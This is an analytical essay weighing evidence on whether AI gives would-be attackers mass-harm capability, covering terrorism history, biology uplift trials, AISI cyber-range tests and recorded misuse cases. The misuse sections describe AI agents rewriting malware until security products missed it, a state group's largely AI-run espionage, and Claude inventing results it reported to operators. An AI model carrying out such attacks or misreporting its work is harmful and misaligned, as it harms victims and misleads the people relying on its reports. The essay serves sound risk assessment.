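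Some deaths can also be attributed to both states and terrorists. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that violence in the wars after 9/11 killed 905,000 to 940,000 people, about 300 times as many as the attacks did. Disease, hunger and the collapse of health services bring the total to between 4.5 and 4.7 million, according to Népszava's *Negyedszázados mérleg* (2026). Richard Haass, a former American official, thinks the United States would probably not have invaded Iraq without 9/11 (*Postwar retreat*, 2026). Critics of restriction can cite these wars as evidence that frightened governments do more damage than the people they fear, while advocates can point to how much destruction 19 hijackers set off with few means of their own. Both have a point, because either stopping the hijackers or responding with more restraint would probably have prevented most of these deaths.

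### Aum Shinrikyo

*Terrorism is Less of an Existential Threat than Russia and China*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that terrorism could threaten the existence of Western democracies only if a group obtained weapons of mass destruction. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, probably tried harder than any other group to obtain them. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that an apocalyptic war was coming. He attracted tens of thousands of followers, mostly in Japan and Russia, who gave the cult hundreds of millions of dollars. Aum also recruited well-trained young scientists, engineers and doctors.

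After its candidates lost badly in Japan's 1990 election, the cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons. Over the next few years, members attempted several attacks with botulinum toxin and anthrax, which killed nobody as far as investigators know. When the cult sprayed anthrax from its Tokyo headquarters in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell, but the strain was harmless.

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five crowded trains in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died, thousands went to hospital, and a fourteenth victim died of her injuries in 2020.

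Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a 2011 study of the cult's weapons. They concluded that the biological programme failed largely because its staff lacked the practical skill that people gain by working with experienced colleagues. Asahara gave important jobs to loyal followers over better-qualified ones, and secrecy made it hard to get help. The chemists were more capable, but they rushed to prepare the subway attack because the cult expected a police raid, and the sarin they made was of poor quality. Before that, the police had largely left Aum alone for years, so police interference can't explain most of its failures.

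Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes as well as Aum, also stresses know-how that teams build up through practice and can't easily write down. If she is right, even a model that answered every question would supply only part of what Aum lacked. The Islamic State's attempt to make chemical weapons supports her view. The group had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but the mustard gas it made between 2015 and 2017 was weaker than what armies used in the First World War.

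Danzig and his colleagues did not find Aum's failure reassuring. They compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which many chambers are harmless but some are loaded.

### Why no attack on the scale of 9/11 has followed

Al-Qaeda wanted such weapons too. According to Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, American forces in Afghanistan after 9/11 found evidence of this, including laboratories, plans for nerve agents and signs of contact with Pakistani nuclear scientists. But al-Qaeda carried out its deadliest attack with hijacked airliners, and no terrorist attack since has been as deadly. RUSI's *Whatever Happened to Mass-Effect Terrorism?* (2026) calls this a mystery. It warns against complacency because of new motivations, better means of delivery and weapons devised with AI.

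One explanation is that governments got better at stopping attacks. Haass gives them much of the credit, and Interaksyon reports that police now stop the vast majority of terrorist plots at the planning stage. The Libertarian Institute's *Resistance Is Futile* argues that for decades nobody has been able to run a major terrorist organisation in Europe or North America. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11* (2026) notes that the 9/11 plot took several years and 19 hijackers sent by a foreign organisation. Police have many chances to discover a conspiracy of that size.

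If policing is the main reason there have been few major attacks since 2001, that record gives little reason to expect the same once attackers can use AI, because someone who used AI in place of accomplices would give the police fewer chances to discover the plot. Lone attackers have so far killed far fewer people than groups have, but that could change if AI gave them the expertise they lack, as Amodei fears.

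Another explanation is that few people want to commit such attacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *What Happened to Cyber 9/11?* (2018), thinks there aren't many terrorists. Gwern, in *terrorism is not effective*, argues that terrorists could commit mass murder by simpler methods than those they usually choose. If terrorists neglect easy ways to kill, a shortage of technology can't be the only thing holding them back. Khan adds that al-Qaeda is no longer fixated on spectacular attacks abroad, because terrorist networks now think a steady series of small attacks achieves nearly as much at far lower cost.

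A shortage of recruits doesn't fully explain the lull, however. A RUSI commentary from March 2026 cites an estimate that al-Qaeda and its immediate affiliates may have 25,000 members, compared with a few hundred in 2001. Most of them are fighting local wars, but some militants still want to kill large numbers of people in the West. Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, recently pointed to a foiled plot to shoot hundreds of Jews in Manchester, according to The Straits Times' *Next 9/11 shock might be being planned where we're not looking* (2026). The foiled plots suggest that the lull depends on both policing and a shortage of recruits.

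### Missing means or missing motives

Advocates of restriction say the death tolls measure only what non-state groups could do with guns, bombs and hijacked planes. Nobody in 1940 could have estimated the danger of nuclear war from the number of people killed by artillery. Aum's record supports this reply, because the group had money, scientists and a leader who wanted mass death, and still killed only a few dozen people.

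Critics answer that motive and organisation were scarce as well as means. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters that the biodefence expert Bruce Ivins seems to have sent. Most terrorists choose weapons they can get easily and trust to work. Critics can also point to earlier warnings. Soon after 9/11, the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon wrote in *The Rise of Complex Terrorism* that the destructive capacity of small groups was steadily increasing, and he expected attacks on the complex systems of modern societies to prove deadlier in the end than nuclear or biological ones. Nothing like that has happened so far. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to lower some barriers for extremists without transforming terrorism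 overnight.

The critics are probably right about most terrorists, but a few exceptions are enough to support the case for restriction, and Aum was one. The number of serious attempts is therefore a better guide to the risk than the number of past deaths. Suppose that only Aum and al-Qaeda seriously tried over the past 50 years to obtain weapons that could kill on a vast scale. If AI gave each such group a one-in-ten chance of killing 10 million people, and groups kept trying at the same rate, the risk of such an attack would be 0.4 per cent a year, or 40,000 expected deaths a year. That is more than four times the yearly toll in the Global Terrorism Database, but about a fiftieth of Rummel's yearly average for deaths caused by governments.

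The one-in-ten chance is invented, and would be far too high if practical skill remains the main obstacle. The rate of attempts could also rise, because some people who would like to kill millions may never have tried, knowing they would fail. Lists of past attempts would not include them. Harmouch believes the barriers are already falling for al-Qaeda, which has regained safe havens while American intelligence has lost reach and useful technologies have spread.

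Rummel concluded that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely", and by his count democracies committed only about 1 per cent of the twentieth century's democide. His evidence is therefore strongest against rulers whom nobody can check. Stalin and Mao controlled the army, the police, the courts and the press. A rule about who may train the largest AI models would not by itself give anyone that much power, but it could move a country in that direction. According to Rummel, nearly all the people killed by democracies were foreigners in wartime, and the officials responsible relied on secrecy, censorship and lies. His account suggests watching for secret AI projects, which would create similar conditions.

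The historical record may understate the future danger from states as well as from terrorists, because both lacked AI. No dictator Rummel studied could use it to do the work of informers and guards.

### What a short record can show

If the risk in the earlier example, a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people, had existed since 1945, there would be about a two-in-three chance that no such attack would have happened by now. Someone looking back would probably see only ordinary terrorism, but the true average would be 50,000 deaths a year, nearly six times the toll in the database. Eighty years without such an attack can rule out a yearly chance above about 4 per cent with reasonable confidence, but only if conditions stayed the same throughout, and it cannot rule out a chance of 1 per cent or less.

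The pattern of smaller attacks gives some further evidence about how likely large ones are. Aaron Clauset and his colleagues found that attacks become roughly 25 times rarer with each tenfold increase in the death toll. In 2013, he and Ryan Woodard used such patterns to estimate an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 since 1968, which would make 9/11 unusual but not extremely improbable.

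Extending the same curve to an attack that kills 10 million people gives a chance of less than one in a million a year. That figure is reassuring only if future attackers use the same weapons. The curve mostly describes bombings and shootings, in which the harm ends soon after the attack, whereas a contagious pathogen would go on spreading. Data on bombings also cannot show how often someone would release a pathogen.

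The total for governments also depends on a few extreme cases. The Soviet Union and Communist China account for more than half of Rummel's original 170 million, and most of those deaths fell within a few decades under two rulers, Stalin and Mao. Someone in 1910 who judged by the previous hundred years of European government would have badly underestimated the deaths to come, but it would be just as rash to assume that every century will have rulers like these.

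The record contains no nuclear war, the worst thing states could do with their existing weapons. RUSI's *The Next Global Shock Could be Infinitely Worse* (2026) argues that 45 years without nuclear use during the Cold War "barely moves the needle" in judging the long-term danger. It cites counts of 9 to 22 near misses. Like Aum's failures, near misses are useful because they happen more often than catastrophes and show which precautions held and which failed. But researchers can't tell from them how many near misses to expect for each nuclear war, because no such war has happened yet.

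## Controlled tests: how much AI helps would-be attackers

Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but lacked practical skill, and the historical record can't show whether AI would have supplied that skill. Researchers can test part of this question by giving AI to volunteers and measuring what they achieve, or by letting a model attempt an attack in a simulation. The results are evidence about premise 1, that some AI capabilities allow a person or a small group to cause mass harm.

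### How an uplift study works

To measure uplift, researchers compare what people achieve with and without AI. They randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one that can use the internet but not AI, and one that can use both. If volunteers chose their own group, those who chose AI might be more motivated or more able, and that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. The control group has internet access because would-be attackers would still have textbooks, search engines and instructional videos if AI were restricted.

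Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that requires similar skills. In the best studies, the people who judge the results don't know which participants had access to AI. The researchers in these studies also register their main comparison in advance, so they can't run dozens of comparisons and report the most striking one.

Small studies can easily mislead. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a marker protein fragment. If a study of this size found that three of five people succeeded with AI and one of five without it, the threefold difference could be due to chance. Even if AI had no effect, at least three of the four successes would fall in the AI group about one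 time in four.

Researchers express uncertainty about an effect as an interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data. They often give uplift as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, and an interval that includes 1 means the data are consistent with no effect. Intervals can stay wide even in large groups if hardly anyone succeeds, because the comparison depends on a few people.

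### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of hands-on work. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

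Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks resembled stages in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a stock that included irrelevant ones.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 per cent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly reducing or greatly increasing success. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

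The other results slightly favoured the AI group, which had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

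Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 86 per cent probability that AI helps at all. This is the most informative figure in the paper, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial, so it deserves less confidence than a planned comparison.

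The British government had made a bolder claim two months before the paper appeared. Its Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work "that would previously have been out of reach". Some beginners in the Active Site trial did succeed with AI at work that sounds far beyond them. Without a control group, this would have looked like uplift, but about as many beginners succeeded with search engines and videos.

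### Bad advice and missing skill

The effect may have been weak because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the unwritten practical know-how that Aum's biological programme lacked. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like.

The models also often recommended the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA task, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, analysed participants' conversations with the models. It found that incorrect advice was frequent, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. It also reports that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

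If they are right, the trial is less reassuring than it first appeared, because developers can correct a model's bad advice much more easily than beginners can gain years of practice. But better advice does not guarantee better lab work. Testing whether it helps would require repeating the trial with current models, and no one appears to have published such a trial.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, also doubt that inexperience was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive without a teacher, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder. But nearly everyone failed at the other core tasks, so how much protection inexperience gives depends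 on which tasks an attack requires.

### Tests of knowledge and planning

Models do much better on written tests. For the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, virologists wrote questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. O3 was among the models available to beginners in the Active Site trial, but they got little measurable benefit from it.

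The test excludes explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes using the test on another model, says that the test measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from beginning to end. A high score therefore shows that some of what an attacker needs is available, but not that a beginner can use it.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is well above 1, which is good evidence that AI helps beginners answer these kinds of questions.

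The comparison with experts is weaker. Beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the beginners had ample time. Only ten people worked on the written problems, alternating between using AI and working without it. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so people may get more out of the same models as they learn to use AI.

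Developers have mostly tested planning, which falls between answering a question and working in a laboratory. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI published early studies of this kind, using models that are now obsolete, and neither found that AI gave participants a clear advantage. Anthropic later gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude, the company's AI model, with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), each group had only eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Of the seven developers the institute examined in July 2025, only Anthropic had reported a trial of this sort.

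Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored higher and made fewer important errors than those without AI, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026). Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training, so it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. The company's small laboratory test in 2024 had found no evidence that Claude improved performance. These trials compare people with AI to people without it, but the groups are tiny and the company chose the design. Outside graders reduce the risk of biased scoring, but the task itself could still favour one result.

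A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a workable plan. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment, reports that in a trial with the later model Claude Mythos Preview, no participant produced a plan that expert graders thought was both greatly improved by the model and credibly executable.

Much of the biological evidence on the newest models comes from tests without human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's model predicted the results of unpublished experiments, devised methods in computational biology and carried out a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. These tests show what a model can do alone, but not how much more it would help a person than the internet would.

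### What the biological tests leave out

Nobody in these trials wanted to hurt anyone. Compared with a fanatic, paid students may give up sooner, or they may be more stable and better at following a procedure. The trials estimate how likely an attempt is to succeed but not how often people would try, which matters equally in calculating the risk from many actors.

The Active Site participants also had a fully equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues did not have them obtain materials or set up the laboratory, and tested the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to do all of this work, as a single project, without attracting attention. Secrecy made it harder for Aum to get help, whereas the students had no reason to hide their work. The share who completed the core tasks, 5 to 7 per cent, is therefore a very poor guide to the share of amateurs who could mount an attack.

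Other omissions may mean the trial understates the danger. It used models from 2025, and its participants were beginners. A person with some biological training would be better at asking the right question and spotting a bad answer. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents, which carry out multi-step computer tasks by themselves, let experts test and refine far more designs than before. A trial with beginners can't measure this, even though a small team with some skill may be closer to causing a catastrophe than thousands of novices.

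MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had asked whether the model would let a well-resourced team do without the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it would not. MCNAIR notes that such assessments depend heavily on tests that need a lot of human work. These tests are slow to repeat for each new model, and few specialists are available to take part.

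The Active Site trial compared unfiltered AI with no AI. Even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure the benefit of restriction, because under most proposed restrictions the public would keep using AI with safeguards. If those safeguards fail, restriction prevents little of the uplift. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information from models despite the safeguards. The uplift prevented by restricting open-weight models is therefore the measured uplift minus the help that people could still get from closed ones.

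### Attacks on simulated computer networks

Cyberattack tests usually measure what a model can do without human help. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. One network, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps in sequence to take over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. That version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial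 equipment.

Ten attempts is a small sample here too. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the later one would still do at least this much better by chance about one time in five. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, as are the results of a harder test that AISI published in December.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successful attempts |
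|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

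The Last Ones had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. The network in the December test, Zero Energy, had stronger protections and no deliberately planted weaknesses. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, so its true success rate on this network is likely above about 75 per cent. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

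The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice and respond to an intrusion, and one standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But AISI thinks larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes its view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". That reasonably describes the models' skill, but it would be wrong to treat the success rate as a minimum for attacks on defended companies.

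The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, was more cautious. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. In September, the security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had similarly found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, though not in fully hardened ones.

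### Why the cyber evidence is stronger

A simulated network can run the same software as a real one, so a model that breaks into it has done much of what a real attack would involve. Biological tests resemble real attacks less closely. Researchers can watch a beginner grow harmless cells, but they have to infer how well that person would handle a dangerous pathogen in a makeshift laboratory over months.

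Cyber tests are also easier to repeat. AISI can run a new model on the same network a dozen times within days, for a few hundred dollars per run. Active Site's trial needed a laboratory, 153 people and eight weeks, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended, when newer models were already out. Cyber researchers can also check their results against attacks on real organisations, whereas nobody has a comparable record of biological attacks with AI.

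AISI's network attacks had no human participants or control group, so they are not uplift studies and did not measure how much the models help a human attacker. They are indirectly relevant because if a model can complete an attack from a stated goal, someone who could never have done the work may need only to supply the goal and a way into the network. A skilled hacker would gain less in ability but might attack far more targets.

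The evidence that AI helps attackers is stronger for cyberattacks than for engineered plagues, but cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people. Attacks on hospitals or power supplies could kill, but neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy measures that. The cyber results therefore give good support to the claim that AI provides dangerous skill, and much weaker support to premise 1, which requires mass harm.

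### What each side can draw from a null result

The main comparison in the Active Site trial produced a null result, meaning that it found no statistically significant difference. Critics of restriction can cite this as a warning against relying on written tests. Models that outscored most virologists did not measurably help beginners finish the core tasks, so a rule that treats a high score as proof of danger might burden everyone for little gain. The trial is also evidence against a very large effect. Hong and colleagues planned it on the assumption that AI would raise completion of the core tasks from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent, but the trial found no increase close to that size.

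Advocates of restriction reply that the trial was too small to detect a more modest effect. This is a strong reply because, given how few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Someone who had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely should respond to a null result by lowering their confidence in the doubling only from 50 to about 40 per cent. If they had instead thought a tripling and no effect equally likely, their confidence in the tripling should fall from 50 to about 22 per cent. A trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's success rate.

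The pooled estimate of 1.4 is also consistent with both sides, because the added harm depends on how likely an attack was without AI. Suppose an attack would kill 10 million people, and amateurs have a one-in-1,000 chance of carrying one out each year without AI. Multiplying that chance by 1.4 adds 4,000 expected deaths a year. If the original chance is one in a million, the same uplift adds four. The trial can't show which starting chance is closer to the truth, because its participants started with a laboratory and faced few of the obstacles that stop real attackers.

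The two sides also disagree about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Critics would restrict nothing until an effect has been demonstrated, because restrictions are sure to do some harm. Advocates would wait for convincing evidence of safety before releasing a model, because nobody can recall its weights afterward. Even on the critics' interpretation, a null result applies only to models no more capable than those in the trial. It could support publishing the weights of a model from mid-2025, but a more accurate successor would need a new test.

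## Recorded misuse of deployed AI systems

Records of misuse show what people with worse intentions than the volunteers in the laboratory trials have done with deployed AI systems. Most come from the companies that run the systems, and the companies choose what to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical. Such a collection can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how common it is.

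### States

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other systems and sorted the data it collected. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example it worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

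Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. The report doesn't name the victims or estimate the damage. It also gives no evidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, so outsiders can't check this. The AI's share of the work doesn't show how much it added to the group's abilities. The group relied mainly on standard hacking tools that anyone can get, and a well-funded state group could probably have broken into some of these organisations without AI, though more slowly.

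The attribution of a Russian group that Anthropic stopped in 2026 has more public support. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and took more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it.

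Other cases are harder to assign to a state. A Chinese-speaking team that targeted about fifty organisations included two undergraduates. Its AI agents searched security equipment around the clock for unknown flaws and produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month. Anthropic calls the operation espionage but names no sponsor. Anthropic also found that a cell in northern Yemen, where the Houthi movement controls most of the territory, was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Within hours of test-firing a guided rocket, the cell's members were asking Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic banned their accounts, but they had already built simulation software that works without Claude.

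People working for the authorities in China, Iran and Mali used Claude to track dissidents or build surveillance systems. This is misuse by governments, but these governments did not control the AI they used. They bought access to a commercial service or evaded its restrictions, so limits on access could in principle reduce some abuse by rulers as well as attacks by small groups.

### Research that could support biological weapons

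The September report also contains five biological cases. Anthropic believes that no company had published evidence of this kind before.

In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application about the chikungunya virus. The applicants proposed to do gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, at a military research institute. The request came from a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and began sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. Claude later gave editorial help with the project's research papers.

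Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's better models limited the researcher to its weakest ones, which the company thinks gave mostly clerical help. A much stronger model, Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the project was about weakening a virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, and the stated aim of one was to find painkillers and antidepressants.

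None of these cases is a documented attempt to make a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and it says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat. In 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions to protect the scientists, so no one else can judge whether its suspicions are reasonable. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, but it gives no reason to think the account is false. Anthropic concludes that companies can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. A company with closed models is well placed to sell this kind of tiered access.

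The cases also fit poorly with the usual argument for restriction, which is that AI could give a disturbed loner a virologist's ability. These users were trained scientists, several of them with laboratories or state support, and AI sped up their planning, analysis and paperwork. If one of their programmes did turn to weapons, the danger would come from a government, which threats can often deter. But the selection may be misleading, because an amateur whom the filters stopped at the first question would probably not be chosen as a case study.

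### Organised crime

The clearest evidence of actual harm comes from criminal use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation run with Claude Code, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-written ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). The ransomware seller is a good example of what advocates of restriction fear, because AI seems to have supplied a skill the criminal lacked.

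By 2026 the thefts were larger. Anthropic stopped several sets of hackers it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a loose group that steals data and threatens to publish it. The hackers took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One affiliate used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In an attack on an energy company, the hackers claimed they could control the current in home electric car chargers. Anthropic reports no physical damage, but this is one of the few criminal cases in which it seems possible.

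ShinyHunters carried out large thefts before it used these tools, so AI probably added speed and volume more than new abilities. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, and that people directed every step of several of the most serious ones. It still concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases give this some support, but nobody knows how much the same hackers would have stolen without Claude.

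According to RUSI, a June 2026 analysis by Anthropic documented increasing use of AI models to write malicious software, steal login details and copy data out of victims' systems. RUSI also mentions a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run romance and investment scams and impersonate the police, until OpenAI disrupted it in July. Because these crimes do minor harm to many people or serious harm to a few, they are a poor guide to whether someone could kill thousands, and as already noted, most criminals have good reasons not to try.

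The case Google reported in May 2026 involved a more advanced skill. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case of its kind. A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular system administration tool. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, the AI found a mistaken assumption in the program's logic that conventional scanning tools might have missed.

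The criminals planned to attack many systems at once. Google alerted the software's maker, which issued a patch, and the criminals' own errors had probably hindered them too. Google was highly confident that AI had helped them. It did not identify the model, but it didn't believe they had used its own, Gemini, according to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026). The case therefore shows that criminals can get expert help from some AI model, but not whether that model was open or closed, which is the most relevant fact for the debate about open weights.

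### Lone individuals

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. Anthropic believes the activist acted alone. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. With Claude's help, the activist then built a dark-web search engine where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted political movement. The operation lasted a month and used access codes stolen from Anthropic's paying customers.

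This is the best recorded evidence that AI lets an individual do what used to take a team. The victims lost their privacy, and some may now be in danger from people who find them through the search engine. Anthropic reports no deaths or injuries.

Some lone attackers have also consulted chatbots. In January 2025 a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He was the only person who died. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and OpenAI said the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. AI was one of the two men's sources, but both might have done much the same with a search engine.

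### Terrorist groups

Terrorists have used AI for recruitment and attack planning since at least 2023, according to GNET (2026), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology. It cites findings that the Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda, planning attacks and designing explosives. MEMRI, which monitors Middle Eastern media, collected three years of findings on AI use by al-Qaeda, Hezbollah, Hamas and others, according to The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025). In a preface to MEMRI's study, the retired American general Paul Funk suggests that AI may help jihadists most by finding unknown weaknesses in infrastructure. That is a forecast, but the recorded cases of this kind so far involve spies and criminals. Broekaert and Clarke, who study how the Islamic State has adopted earlier technologies,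 call for a "grounded and sober" view of what it might do with AI.

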